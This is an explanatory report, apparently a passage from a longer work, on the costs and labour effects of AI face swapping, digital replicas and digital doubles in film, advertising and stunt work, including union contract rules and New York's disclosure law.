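With these numbers, the network takes as much work as a new digital head at (90 − 60) / (8 − 5) = 10 shots. At 50 shots, the network saves 120 days, about a quarter of the work. If the studio already owns a usable head, as with Johnson's, the break-even point rises to 27 shots, which gives studios a financial reason to keep an actor's scan.

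The last row shows why a model that needs no training may not be the cheapest overall. It costs almost nothing to set up, but in this example the repairs make each shot slightly more expensive than a digital head would, so the digital head is cheaper beyond 55 shots. If better models cut the repairs from nine days a shot to four, this method would be the cheapest in the table for any number of shots. Most of the potential saving is therefore in hair, head shape and repairs, which took up much of the time Afterparty's artists spent on *Étoile*.

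Set-up costs recur for each actor, so a production should count shots per actor rather than per film. The *Shang-Chi* team trained five main models for 51 shots. With my invented figures, that job would take 705 artist days with networks and 708 with digital heads. If all 51 shots had shown the same actor, the network would have taken 345 days and the digital head 468. The university did find its method cheaper, so its set-up was probably quicker than in my example, or its saving on each shot was larger.

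The formula also treats all shots as equal, but they differ in length and difficulty. A shot in *Étoile* lasted about 12 seconds on average, whereas a fall may last only one. Counting seconds instead of shots would help, though a second of a spinning dancer with loose hair still costs more than a second of a distant rider. Productions also combine methods. Afterparty both trained networks and built a digital copy of Lou de Laâge, so it paid for at least part of both set-ups.

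### The published figures

David Fincher's *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) starred Brad Pitt as a man who is born old and grows younger. According to The News International's *David Fincher justifies AI use* (2026), Fincher recalled that the film's effects took three years and cost more than $35 million. He said software can now make a 49-year-old actor look 24 by erasing wrinkles and changing the size of the ears and nose.

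For the early part of *Benjamin Button*, the effects company Digital Domain replaced smaller actors' heads with a digital head of an aged Pitt in about 325 shots. If the whole $35 million had gone on those shots, they would have cost about $108,000 each. That average mixes set-up with work on individual shots, and some of the money probably paid for other effects. One total isn't enough to separate the set-up cost, F, from the cost per shot, c, but a second bill for a similar job with a different number of shots would be enough to estimate both.

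Fincher did not say what the AI work on the new film cost. Smoothing the wrinkles of a man in his sixties is also easier than creating an 80-year-old face and making it act on another person's body. The comparison is good evidence that this kind of work used to be slow and expensive, but it doesn't measure how much AI saves.

Studios have said more about time than about money. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, told investors that generative AI had helped to produce a shot of a collapsing building for the Argentine series *The Eternaut* ten times faster than conventional tools would have, and that the shot would not otherwise have been feasible on the show's budget. The shot had no face in it, and viewers forgive a slightly wrong building more readily than a slightly wrong face. If Netflix would not have made the shot without AI, it gained a shot rather than saving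 money. In October, *L’IA promet de transformer vos films et séries* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported that studios were starting to count their savings on effects, while the benefit to viewers was less evident.

Estimated savings for whole films made with AI are a poor guide to what face swapping saves. Doug Liman's *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, which its makers bill as the first fully generated feature of studio quality, cost $70 million, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*. Liman filmed Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and other actors in a grey box in London. The savings come mainly from not travelling to locations or building sets, and the film still needed its cast.

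### *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*

Fincher's new film for Netflix, written by Quentin Tarantino and starring Pitt as a stuntman, has become the main test of these arguments. It opened in American IMAX cinemas on 25 November 2026 and reaches Netflix on 23 December, according to AlloCiné's *Le nouveau film policier de Brad Pitt* (2026).

In a *Telegraph* interview quoted by Strange, Fincher defended the disputed beach scene, to which the crew added the scanned actors afterwards. He said that faster and easier tools let a filmmaker take more risks. He also made a moral argument, that AI changes the surface of a performance but not the acting: "there are no sliders that allow me to change performance." He added that people who object to AI on principle ought to have objected to *Benjamin Button* too, since the older process was harder and "much more opaque".

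That last point is a fair reply to people who object only to the artificial result. It is a weaker reply to people who object to how AI companies train their models, or to how few people the new method employs, because neither complaint applied to *Benjamin Button* in the same way. The claim about performance also depends on what counts as a performance. A walk along a beach is a modest performance, and the actors did not perform it on that beach.

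Strange, who writes about AI and Hollywood, found no moment in the film that broke the illusion. Strange thought it would be fine to put actors on the Moon this way, but objected to doing it for a beach, which is easy to reach, and would have preferred a body double filmed from behind, even if viewers could half tell that it wasn't Pitt.

This objection is relevant to cost as well as taste, because a saving depends on what the production would otherwise have done. The digital actors probably cost less than bringing the cast back to the beach for another day, but they cost more than filming two doubles from behind. Strange was "certain AI saved Fincher millions" but offered no calculation.

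Any estimate of the savings depends on the film's budget, and reports of the budget for *The Adventures of Cliff Booth* disagree. Strange gives roughly $120 million, including $80 million in fees for Pitt, Fincher and Tarantino, which leaves $40 million to make the film. World of Reel, a film news site citing Matt Belloni's reporting at Puck, gives the same $80 million in fees ($40 million for Pitt and $20 million each for the other two) but a total of about $200 million. Tarantino also put the budget at about $200 million, according to What's on Netflix's *Quentin Tarantino Reveals New Details About ‘The Adventures of Cliff Booth’*.

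State records support the higher figure. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix, Sony Win California Tax Credits for Film Productions* (2025) reported a $20 million credit for an untitled Netflix feature with 110 planned filming days in California. What's on Netflix's *‘The Adventures of Cliff Booth’* identified a Netflix project with 110 filming days as Fincher's film, partly from its code name, UFP25, and gave its approved qualifying expenditure as $105,927,000. That amount excludes pay for the director, writer and stars, which California's scheme does not cover. Adding the $80 million in fees brings the total to about $186 million, and the rest of the cast and any spending outside California could easily account for the remaining $14 million. A film with $40 million to spend after fees could not have planned $106 million of qualifying costs. Since $200 million less $80 million is $120 million, the lower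 figure may be the budget after fees, in which case Strange subtracted them twice.

Dividing the $105.9 million total by 110 days of filming gives about $963,000 a day. This is an upper limit on the cost of one extra day, because the total also covers sets, preparation and probably some of the effects. At that limit, avoiding one day would pay for almost nine shots at the average *Benjamin Button* price of $108,000 a shot, ignoring inflation. A short beach sequence could therefore pay for itself even with the old method, if the production would otherwise have gone back to the beach.

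The film's only documented cost reduction is its tax credit, which is unrelated to AI and worth about a tenth of the budget.

### Fewer takes and shorter days

Fincher's larger claims go beyond replacing faces to the shoot itself. He is famous for asking actors to repeat a scene dozens of times, and sometimes the best expression comes in one take and the best reading of the line in another. On *Cliff Booth* the team used AI to combine the two, adjusting the lips to match the chosen sound. According to the Russian site Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, which cites a report in Variety, the actors spent only four or five days re-recording dialogue, and about 5 per cent of the film needed conventional re-recording. There is no figure for how long the actors would have needed without AI, so the saving is unknown here too. Fincher admitted that a few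 shots were still imperfect but was confident the team could fix them.

For future films, Fincher imagines keeping a full crew, real sets, costumes and lighting, then using AI to correct the focus, move a strand of hair off an actor's eye, adjust a camera movement or make a close-up from existing footage. Reports differ on how many takes would remain. Фильм Про gives 20 to 25, and The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* gives 25. *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying that people "will only have to do it 15 times".

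Halving the number of takes would not halve the shoot, because the crew would still have to light each scene and move the cameras. Fincher also wants to use part of the gain for rest. In an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *David Fincher "could see" Cliff Booth being his last movie*, the 64-year-old director said that the production had worked 12-hour days and that ten was enough. If all 110 planned days had lasted 12 hours, the shoot would have taken 1,320 hours, or 132 ten-hour days. The crew would have to save 220 hours, a sixth of the total, to finish in 110 ten-hour days, and only further savings would shorten the schedule.

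Smaller crews and less transport would save more, though much of that money now goes to wages. Fincher complained to the same interviewer about having to fill a set with 80 people, and suggested that AI could remove the need to move trailers, cameras and other equipment to locations.

Critics have also said that AI damaged the picture in David Fincher's new film. The filmmaker Patrick Tomasso, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, complained that "faces change mid scene" and criticised odd physics and AI-made signs, fire and traffic. Viewers also mocked a trailer shot in which two people ride a wagon facing backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them. Fincher responds in Landymore (2026), *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire*, that AI gives a perfectionist more control: "I'm fixing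 things you may never be aware of."

Both could be right. Viewers notice failed repairs but not successful ones, so online complaints overstate how often the technique fails. Some people also blamed AI after studying the trailer frame by frame, and Strange warns that viewers often mistake ordinary film errors for AI. But Fincher was known for effects that nobody noticed, and people noticed them in this film. A studio may regret saving $50,000 on a shot if that shot is widely shared as an example of bad AI.

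### Metaphysic, Brahma and InterPositive

Investors and studios have put far more money into the technology than any documented saving. Metaphysic, the first face-swapping company to become well known in Hollywood, was founded in 2021 by the Belgian effects artist Chris Umé and the entrepreneur Tom Graham. Umé's Tom Cruise deepfakes, with the impressionist Miles Fisher providing the body, had spread widely on TikTok that year. Metaphysic's best-known film work made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger in Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024). The system ran live during filming, so Zemeckis could watch a younger Hanks on a monitor as Hanks acted. This was de-ageing, not face replacement, but it suggests another possible saving, because a director who sees a problem on the day can ask for another take, which costs far less than a repair six months later.

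Early in 2025 Metaphysic became part of Brahma, an AI company belonging to the group that owns the effects company DNEG. The deal valued Brahma at about $1.4 billion. That price reflected what investors hoped Brahma would earn, and little face replacement had reached cinemas by then. The sale also made commercial sense for a specialist like Metaphysic, because a network's output still needs tracking, hair and compositing, and a large effects group already employs people who do this work.

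Netflix then bought tools of its own. Landymore cites a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that Fincher was using AI post-production software made by InterPositive, a company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Bloomberg reported that Netflix would pay "as much as" $600 million for the firm, which usually means that part of the price depends on later results. If the tools saved Netflix, for illustration, $5 million on each film, the company would need 120 films to recover the full amount. Savings on series would reduce that number, and Netflix may also value keeping the software away from competitors.

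The purchase is a reason for some caution about the enthusiasm around *Cliff Booth*, because the company that paid for the film has also invested heavily in the kind of tools used on it. Fincher has less of a stake than this might suggest, because it is his last film under the Netflix arrangement. Other studios are also turning to AI. The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) described Hollywood in July as increasingly open about forming partnerships with AI start-ups.

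### Who keeps the savings

An effects company that agrees a fixed price for a shot keeps the savings from a quicker method until competitors find it too and bid lower. The studio then gets the benefit. A company that charges for its artists' time loses income when the work takes fewer days. Bull acknowledged that the long list of steps on *Pretty Lethal* was "great for us because it pays the bills". A studio that owns the software can keep the savings from the start, which is probably part of what Netflix paid for.

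A star on a fixed fee earns the same for fewer days on set. If Pitt's reported $40 million was a flat fee, Pitt lost no pay by skipping the beach shoot and gained a free day. The production saved only the expense of having Pitt there. Less famous actors, whose pay is closer to a daily rate, could lose money from the same change.

Directors may use their share of the savings to make more ambitious films. Fincher says so when he talks about risk, and *Cliff Booth* is reportedly the most expensive film that either he or Tarantino has worked on. In the cost model, if the price of a shot halves and the director orders twice as many, the total stays the same apart from the set-up cost. *Étoile* had 20 minutes of replaced faces partly because the technique had become good enough for that to be considered. A producer looking only at the total would see no saving, although the audience sees more of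 the dancing.

Viewers are unlikely to receive any of the savings through lower prices. A Netflix subscription costs the same whether or not the lead actors filmed at the beach, and cinemas don't normally charge less for a cheaper film. Viewers can instead get more films, or better ones. Some viewers, including Strange, would rather have the double.

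## Why do advertisers pay to use a face without the person on set?

An advertiser may want hundreds of versions of an advert for different languages, countries, shops and days, whereas a film needs only one finished version of each shot. The celebrity's time limits how many versions a crew can film. Stefano D'Anna, president of the football media company Footballco, says in Digiday's *Coca-Cola’s AI-powered José Mourinho campaign could signal a shift in celebrity partnerships* that a star has traditionally given a brand one or two hours. If the star licenses a digital copy of their face, the advertiser can keep making adverts after the shoot.

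Like film productions, advertisers also save on the shoot. Sarah May Bates, a creative director at the agency RPA, estimates that AI tools cut costs such as travel and shoot logistics by 40 to 50 per cent. The bigger attraction is the low cost of each extra version.

### The cost of an extra version

Let L be the celebrity's fee and n the number of versions. If a conventional campaign needs d shooting days at a cost of D each, the cost per version is

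(L + d·D) / n

As with effects shots, a licensed face has a set-up cost, F, and then a small cost, v, for each version:

(L + F) / n + v

The figures in the table are invented. The fee is $1 million whether or not the person is on set. A shooting day costs $300,000 and yields five versions. The digital copy costs $400,000 to build and $2,000 for each version.

| Versions | Shooting days | Filmed, cost per version | Licensed face, cost per version |
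|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $260,000 | $282,000 |
| 50 | 10 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| 500 | 100 | $62,000 | $4,800 |

The digital copy costs less from the sixth version onward, when the conventional campaign needs a second day of filming. No star would give an advertiser 100 days, so in the last row of the table the advertiser is buying adverts that it would never have filmed.

The star may want a share of the savings. In this example, the digital copy saves $2.5 million at 50 versions, so the advertiser could pay up to that much more in fees and be no worse off. Approvals by the brand, the lawyers and the star's representatives also cost money. If they raise the cost of each additional version from $2,000 to $10,000, the average cost per version at 500 versions rises from $4,800 to $12,800.

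### Willis, Khan and Mourinho

In 2021 Bruce Willis appeared in a series of adverts for the Russian telecoms company MegaFon without acting in them. The AI company Deepcake trained a network for 14 days on 34,000 images of Willis in his thirties and early forties, then put his face on a body double, Konstantin Solovyov, according to Freethink's *Bruce Willis sells his likeness for a deepfake ad*. Willis received an estimated $1 million to $2 million. The face swap gave MegaFon a younger Willis than it could have filmed, because he was by then in his sixties.

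The following year, some news outlets reported that Willis had sold the rights to his face. His spokesperson told the BBC that he had "no partnership or agreement" with Deepcake. According to Fortune's *Bruce Willis denies selling the rights to his face* (2022), the company replied that Willis had consented to the digital copy and supplied a lot of material for it, but that the rights "are his by default". Tomorrow's World Today reported that Deepcake also said it did not know the terms of Willis's contract with MegaFon.

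These statements fit together if Willis made a deal with MegaFon and MegaFon hired Deepcake. In that case, he licensed his face for one campaign and did not sell permanent rights to it. But Deepcake still had a trained network afterwards, and reportedly needed only three to five days to recreate Willis for any later job that his representatives approved. In March 2022, his family announced that he had aphasia, a language disorder, and would step away from acting. A licence therefore needs to specify who keeps the trained network and who can approve new uses if the person no longer can.

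Also in 2021, Cadbury's Indian gift-box brand, Celebrations, ran a Diwali campaign in which the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan urged people to shop at named local stores. The agency Ogilvy regenerated Khan's face and voice to make him appear to say each store's name, according to the agency's award entry on Love the Work (2022), an advertising awards site. This was closer to altering lip movements than to replacing a face. Facebook and YouTube showed viewers the version naming the shops nearest to them, and shop owners could make their own versions on a website.

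WPP's *Ogilvy and Wavemaker* (2022) reports 130,000 adverts, more than 2,000 stores and 94 million views. Each advert therefore averaged about 720 views, too small an audience to justify hiring a film crew and Khan for each one.

The agency credits the campaign with a large rise in sales. The award entry gives growth of 30 per cent on the previous Diwali, and Ogilvy (2022) gives 35 per cent on Diwali 2019, against a target of a 10 per cent fall. If both figures measure the same thing, sales in 2020 were already about 4 per cent above 2019, so the jump in 2021 was not simply a recovery from the pandemic. But the figures come from the agency that made the adverts, and no region was left without the adverts for comparison. A conventional advert with Khan might also have raised sales a lot.

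For the 2026 World Cup, Coca-Cola sponsored a more ambitious licensed series, *José vs. Mourinho*, in which two digital versions of the football manager José Mourinho argued opposite sides of the day's talking points. Coca-Cola's *Footballco and Coca‑Cola Present ‘José vs. Mourinho’* (2026) says that Mourinho worked with the makers to capture his image and personality, and that the series would have more than 200 pieces over the tournament, about five a day. It was in English, Spanish and Portuguese, with subtitles in ten languages.

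People wrote the scripts after watching the matches, and the brand and Mourinho's representatives approved them before the software delivered the lines. The set-up took several months, longer than for a traditional campaign, partly because of these approvals. The fee is undisclosed. Coca-Cola's published results cover its whole World Cup campaign and include more than 60 billion digital and social impressions. The marketing blog Phable's analysis, *Everything We Can Learn From Coca-Cola’s 60 Billion World Cup Impressions*, judged that these results did not prove a precise return even for the whole campaign.

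Approval gets harder when the audience can influence what an advert says. For the 2026 Super Bowl, Avocados From Mexico offered fans an avatar of the actor Rob Riggle that predicted results and suggested guacamole recipes. A representative told Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) that the brand and Riggle had to approve every possible prediction in advance, "because it's [Riggle's] voice and his face".

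Some deals cover much more than one campaign. In January 2026 the TikTok performer Khaby Lame sold his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong firm, for about $975 million, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity*. The sale included the right to build an AI copy of Lame that can give new performances in many languages. The buyer projected more than $4 billion in annual sales, far more than any result reported for the campaigns above.

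Steve Slivka of the agency Manifest doubts that a digital copy of a celebrity is worth paying for. He told Digiday that celebrities are valuable because people identify with the actual human, and that a virtual character liking a brand "is a ruse and is essentially disposable". This is a serious objection when the copy gives a scripted opinion, as Mourinho's does about a match. It is a weaker objection to the MegaFon adverts, which were short action comedies in which Willis would have been playing a part anyway.

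### How viewers respond

Viewers seem to accept a good face swap. In *Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure*, Whittaker, Mulcahy and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with deepfake adverts of varying quality and found that people judged the high-quality ones much as they judged the originals. *Realistic portrayals of untrue information* (2025), which also reports three studies, found that consumers recognised a deepfaked advert as synthetic only when it carried a clear indication or disclaimer. Viewers' difficulty in spotting deepfakes also helps criminals who fake celebrity endorsements.

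An advertiser with a good swap therefore has little to lose by not disclosing it, and research on labels gives it a reason not to. *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value* tested adverts made with ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion on 358 people recruited online. Disclosing the use of AI made people value the adverts less and lowered their intention to buy, largely because they found them less credible. People's attitudes to AI affected the size of the drop.

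MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* describes a larger analysis that combined eight studies, some using data from Meta. AI labels led people to assume the advert had taken little effort and the product was poor, and click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points. The fall was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advert promoted efficiency.

A click-through rate cannot fall by 2.23 points unless it starts at 2.23 per cent or higher, and many online adverts start well below that. The 2.23-point figure is therefore better evidence that labels reduce clicks than of how many clicks a particular campaign would lose.

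These two pieces of research also concern AI-made adverts in general. Neither tested a celebrity who had agreed to the use of their face, and a label that mentions the agreement might do less damage. Le (2026) offers some support for this, finding that people who thought an advert explained clearly what AI had done found the process more credible and liked the advert more. But Le measured how clear the explanation seemed to people, and those who already liked the advert may have judged its label more generously. Whittaker and colleagues found that a label could help or hurt an advert, depending partly on when it appeared.

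Labels can mislead as well as inform. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of faces outside advertising, paired real and AI-generated faces with both correct and incorrect labels to separate the effect of the face from the effect of viewers' beliefs about it. The researchers point out that if a label changes how people see a face, and not just what they say about it, people cannot notice the change and correct for it. A wrong label would then harm even sceptical viewers. The researchers also argue for labelling human-made pictures.

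Advertisers may underestimate how much consumers dislike AI in adverts. The IAB, a trade body for digital advertising, found that 82 per cent of advertising executives believed Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positive about AI-generated adverts, but only 45 per cent of those consumers did, Digiday reported.

### New York's disclosure law

If labels reduce clicks, few advertisers will add them voluntarily. New York became the first American state to require them on adverts with synthetic performers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect on 9 June 2026.

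The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that makes an advert for property or services to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer it actually knows is in the advert. The law sets no minimum size or screen time for the label. A synthetic performer "is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The definition covers performers made with generative AI or any other "software algorithm", so an invented person made with older computer graphics would count too.

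The New York law therefore does not cover a swapped celebrity face. Viewers would recognise Willis in the MegaFon adverts and Mourinho in the Coca-Cola series, so neither campaign would need a label. Protzmann (2026), a lawyer at the body that runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, makes the same distinction between an invented character and a digital replica of a real person in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*.

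Some face replacements could still need a label. If an advertiser films a dancer and gives the dancer an invented face, the definition probably applies, because nobody on screen is recognisable even though the body and movement are real. Putting a little-known actor's face on the dancer's body is harder to classify. The actor is a real, identifiable person, which suggests the ad needs no label, but few viewers would recognise them.

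The law exempts audio adverts, adverts in which AI only translates a human performer's words, and adverts for films, series, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work. Broadcasters, newspapers and streaming services that merely carry an advert are not liable. According to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026), the law applies to any company whose adverts reach New York consumers, wherever the company is based. An advertiser running a national campaign would probably find it easier to label every copy than to make a separate version for New York. The law gives viewers no express right to sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*.

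The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is trivial for a national television advert. It could matter for a campaign with hundreds of versions if each unlabelled version counts as a separate violation, but the text is unclear on this. In that case, the penalty for 200 unlabelled versions would be $1,000 + 199 × $5,000, or $996,000.

In mid-2026 New York was still the only state with such a law, though a similar bill was pending in California, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. The New York law incidentally favours licensed faces, because an invented spokesperson must carry a label that may put viewers off, while a digital copy of a real actor needs none.

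### What the union contract charges

Most people in adverts are not celebrities and cannot negotiate a million-dollar licence. In the United States, many of them work under the Commercials Contracts, which the performers' union SAG-AFTRA negotiates with the Joint Policy Committee (JPC), a body representing advertisers and agencies. The current agreement runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2028 and is separate from the film and television contract. Members approved it in a vote that closed on 21 May 2025 (Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve 2025 Commercials Contracts Agreement*).

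The SAG-AFTRA (2025) agreement defines a digital replica as a computer program made from a performer's voice, image or performance "that can independently generate new performances". This covers a digital Mourinho that speaks new scripts. It less clearly covers a face-swapping network like the one used on *Étoile*, which needs a double to act out every movement, so a producer could argue that it generates nothing independently. The union could reply that another clause forbids producers to evade the contract by using computer-generated images of a performer, whatever technology made them. The agreement also lets producers keep using effects as they have in the past, which probably protects routine face replacement in an advert that the actor has already filmed.

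Where the replica rules apply, the producer must make commercially reasonable efforts to get consent at least 48 hours before the performance used to create the replica. For performers hired later than that, the period is 24 hours. If the producer asks only on the day and the performer refuses in good faith, the producer can dismiss the performer but must pay them for the day.

Consent must be in writing and signed, and the producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. In the contract's example, a performer in an advert for light yogurt agrees to a replica that floats to represent the yogurt's lightness. The producer may later show the replica riding a magic carpet, since this also conveys lightness, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain. The producer can change the colour of the performer's shirt without asking, but not the colour of their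 hair or eyes.

A performer can consent in advance to future adverts only for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start within the original advert's maximum period of use, which is normally 24 months. Consent to new replica performances lapses during a strike under the contract. When the producer's right to keep the replica ends, the producer must delete every copy and certify the deletion to the performer within 90 days. Deepcake's trained copy of Willis is the kind of asset this rule covers.

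The performer gets 1.5 session fees for each advert in which a replica gives a performance they would otherwise have given in person. The producer also pays the normal fees for showing the advert, and may apply one of the session fees towards them. From 1 April 2026 an on-camera session fee is $855.20, and a year's use on streaming platforms, which includes other digital uses, is $10,000, according to a rate sheet published by XR, an advertising services company. Marcus (2026) reminded advertisers in *JPC Bulletin Regarding Year 2 Commercials Contracts Rate Sheets* that the 4 per cent rise on 1 April did not apply to streaming rates.

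Here is the bill for one new advert that uses a performer's replica and streams for a year. It assumes that minimum rates apply and that the producer credits any holding fees (payments that keep an advert available for use) against the $10,000.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1.5 session fees | $1,282.80 |
| One year's streaming use | $10,000.00 |
| One session fee applied to use | −$855.20 |
| Performer's pay | $10,427.60 |
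| Pension and health contributions at 23.5% | $2,450.49 |
| Total cost to the producer | $12,878.09 |

Advertisers that authorise the JPC to bargain for them contribute 19.95 per cent instead, which lowers the total to $12,507.91. If the producer could apply an in-person session fee in the same way, using the replica would cost an extra half session fee, or $427.60 before contributions. Any saving must therefore come from crew, set and travel costs.

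The cost per advert does not fall with volume, either. Every new advert counts as a new engagement, so ten on these terms would earn the performer $104,276. The costs in the earlier table fall only if a star accepts one fee for any number of versions, and the contract's minimum terms do not allow that for new replica performances.

Edits of an existing advert are much cheaper. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary, a producer can pay seven additional session fees for unlimited editing rights to an advert shown only on social media, websites and similar digital outlets, for as long as the advert can run. That is $5,986.40 at the current rate, or about $3 a version for 2,000 versions. Producers therefore have a strong incentive to describe a change as an edit rather than a new performance.

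The editing rules also put doubles at risk of losing fees. A performer earns no fee for an extra version of an advert if their face no longer appears in it. The rule was probably meant for people cut from a shorter edit, but its wording would also cover a performer whose face the producer has replaced.

The contract forbids producers to use synthetic performers "primarily or materially" to save money on hiring people. A producer that breaks this rule must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned. Proving a producer's motive could be difficult, so the contract also sets a charge that doesn't depend on it. If the advert includes at least one human principal performer on camera, the producer pays 1.5 session fees and benefit contributions to the plans for each synthetic role.

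The wording leaves it unclear whether the producer owes both the use fees and the contributions on them, or only the contributions. For the same year of streaming, at the 23.5 per cent rate, the producer would pay about $11,600 for both or about $3,900 for the contributions alone. Either amount is less than the $12,878 for a human's replica, and none of it goes to an individual performer.

If every performer in the advert is synthetic, the contract sets no price. The producer and the union must negotiate in good faith over what contribution, "if any", is due.

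## Does face swapping take work from stunt performers?

Face swapping has probably given stunt doubles more to do so far, because doubles no longer have to hide their face from the camera if artists are going to replace it. Digital doubles and generated video, two related techniques, are a bigger threat, because a digital double can take a person's place in a fall and generated video can show a fight that nobody performed. There seem to be no published figures on how many stunt jobs either has eliminated, so most of the evidence comes from individual films and from people in the trade.

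### How productions hire and pay stunt performers

On a union production in the United States, a stunt coordinator plans the action, finds performers who can do it and oversees their safety on set. SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt and Safety Digest* (2016), a guide to the film and television contract of the time, lists three kinds of stunt job. A stunt double performs for one particular character. A non-descript performer does general action, such as diving out of the way of a car, and needs another contract to double for a character. A utility performer works by the week and can do any stunt the production needs, including doubling for several characters.

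The minimum pay for a stunt performer has been $1,283 a day or $4,785 a week since 1 July 2026, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). A day of rehearsal for a film pays the same as a day of filming. A performer who does a difficult or dangerous stunt also gets an "adjustment", an extra payment with no set rate. The performer and the production are supposed to agree on the amount beforehand, and the performer can negotiate for more if the production then asks for extra work.

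*Stunts Schedule Break*, an unsigned campaign page from the Covid period, says adjustments range from "a few bucks" to thousands of dollars. In its example, a performer on a film earned $3,746 in weekly pay and $2,603 in adjustments, which made up about 41 per cent of the total before overtime. The campaigners were complaining about a contract threshold that would have cost this performer $1,125 in overtime if the adjustments had been one dollar higher. SAG-AFTRA fixed the problem in an agreement covering Netflix series, but the campaigners said high-risk stunts were much more common in films.

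Adjustments also raise residuals. When a cinema film goes to television or a streaming service, the producer pays 3.6 per cent of the receipts to the main cast, which includes stunt performers, and divides the money by units. Under the rules in the digest, a performer gets a fifth of a unit for each day worked and another fifth for each multiple of the daily minimum they are paid. A double who works one day at the minimum has 0.4 units. If an adjustment doubles the day's pay, the double has 0.6 units, and the residuals rise by half. If the cast shares $1 million and has 400 units in all, this double gets $1,000 without the adjustment and $1,500 with it.

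Film residuals depend on days worked and salary, not on whose face is on screen. A film double therefore keeps them after a face replacement and is in a safer position than a double in an advert.

Many coordinators work on a "flat deal", a single fee with almost no overtime. According to SAG-AFTRA, the 2023 contract added fixed residuals, based on a day's pay, for coordinators who do not perform on camera. Members ratified the 2026 contract with 91.4 per cent in favour, according to Screen Daily. Under it, coordinators who work on several episodes of a series in the same week have a minimum of $7,872 a week, the same as on a film and $1,352 more than the ordinary television rate. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) says that their residuals will be based on two days of a performer's pay instead of one, which is $2,566 at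 the current rate. Performing a stunt on camera adds a third day.

### Doubles who can face the camera

Without face replacement, a director has to film the double from behind, from a distance or in very short shots, and the actor has to do the rest. *Iron Man 3*, *Rampage* and *Étoile* all used face replacement to give doubles more to do.

More time on screen does not automatically bring a double more money, because the minimum rate is paid by the day. A double earns more if the longer performance takes more days to rehearse and shoot, or if the coordinator agrees to a larger adjustment for it.

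Face replacement created work for ballet doubles on *Pretty Lethal*, but some of that work may have replaced better jobs for dancers. Without the technology, the producers might have looked harder for dancers who could act, and a few might have had leading roles.

### Looking like the star

A double who resembles a star can build a career on the resemblance. David Leitch doubled for Brad Pitt in several films, including *Fight Club* and *Troy*, and later directed him in *Bullet Train*. Face swapping makes such a resemblance less valuable. If 30 riders can do a motorcycle stunt but only three could pass for the star, a planned face swap lets the coordinator consider all 30. The other 27 gain a chance at the job, and the three lose much of their bargaining power.

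A stunt double's resemblance to the actor still has some value, because current software leaves more of the double in the final image than producers would like. A double whose head, hair and way of moving are similar to the actor's saves the effects company time, so a sensible coordinator will prefer one. This advantage will shrink as the software gets better at reproducing the actor's head shape.

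Resemblance also matters to the contract's rules on fair hiring. According to the digest, when a character is identifiably a woman, or Black, Hispanic, Asian Pacific or Native American, and the double's sex or race is also identifiable, the coordinator should try to hire a double of the same sex or race. The rule matters because productions have often put stuntmen in wigs to double for actresses. When the audience cannot identify the double, the coordinator has only a general duty to try to hire more women and minorities.

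A producer could argue that a double with a replaced face is not identifiable, so only the general duty applies. The argument is weak when the body is in plain view, but the rule was presumably written with helmets and distant figures in mind, and face swapping gives producers a new way to make the argument. SAG-AFTRA expects coordinators to report a production's breaches of its agreements, which is difficult for coordinators who hope the same producers will hire them again.

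### When a digital double does the stunt

A digital double takes away the stunt work itself, often the best-paid part, because the most dangerous actions earn the largest pay adjustments. In August 2023, during the actors' strike, the news agency AFP interviewed Freddy Bouciegues, the stunt coordinator of *Free Guy* and *Terminator: Dark Fate*. He was most worried about non-descript performers, according to *Rise of the machines* (Arab News, 2023), which carried the interview. He imagined producers deciding not to hire ten people for a scene because "we'll just add them in later via effects and AI."

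AFP also reported that studios were already requiring stunt performers to have body scans on set, often without explaining how or when they would use the scans. A production could use a scan to put a performer's body in a scene the performer never worked on. The studios said at the time that they had offered informed consent and payment.

Bouciegues expected stunt work to continue but get "smaller and more precise", with effects taking over what is too dangerous for a person. Neill Blomkamp's racing film *Gran Turismo* (2023) already divided the work this way. It mostly used stunt drivers in real cars on real tracks, and added computer-generated effects for one especially complex and dangerous scene.

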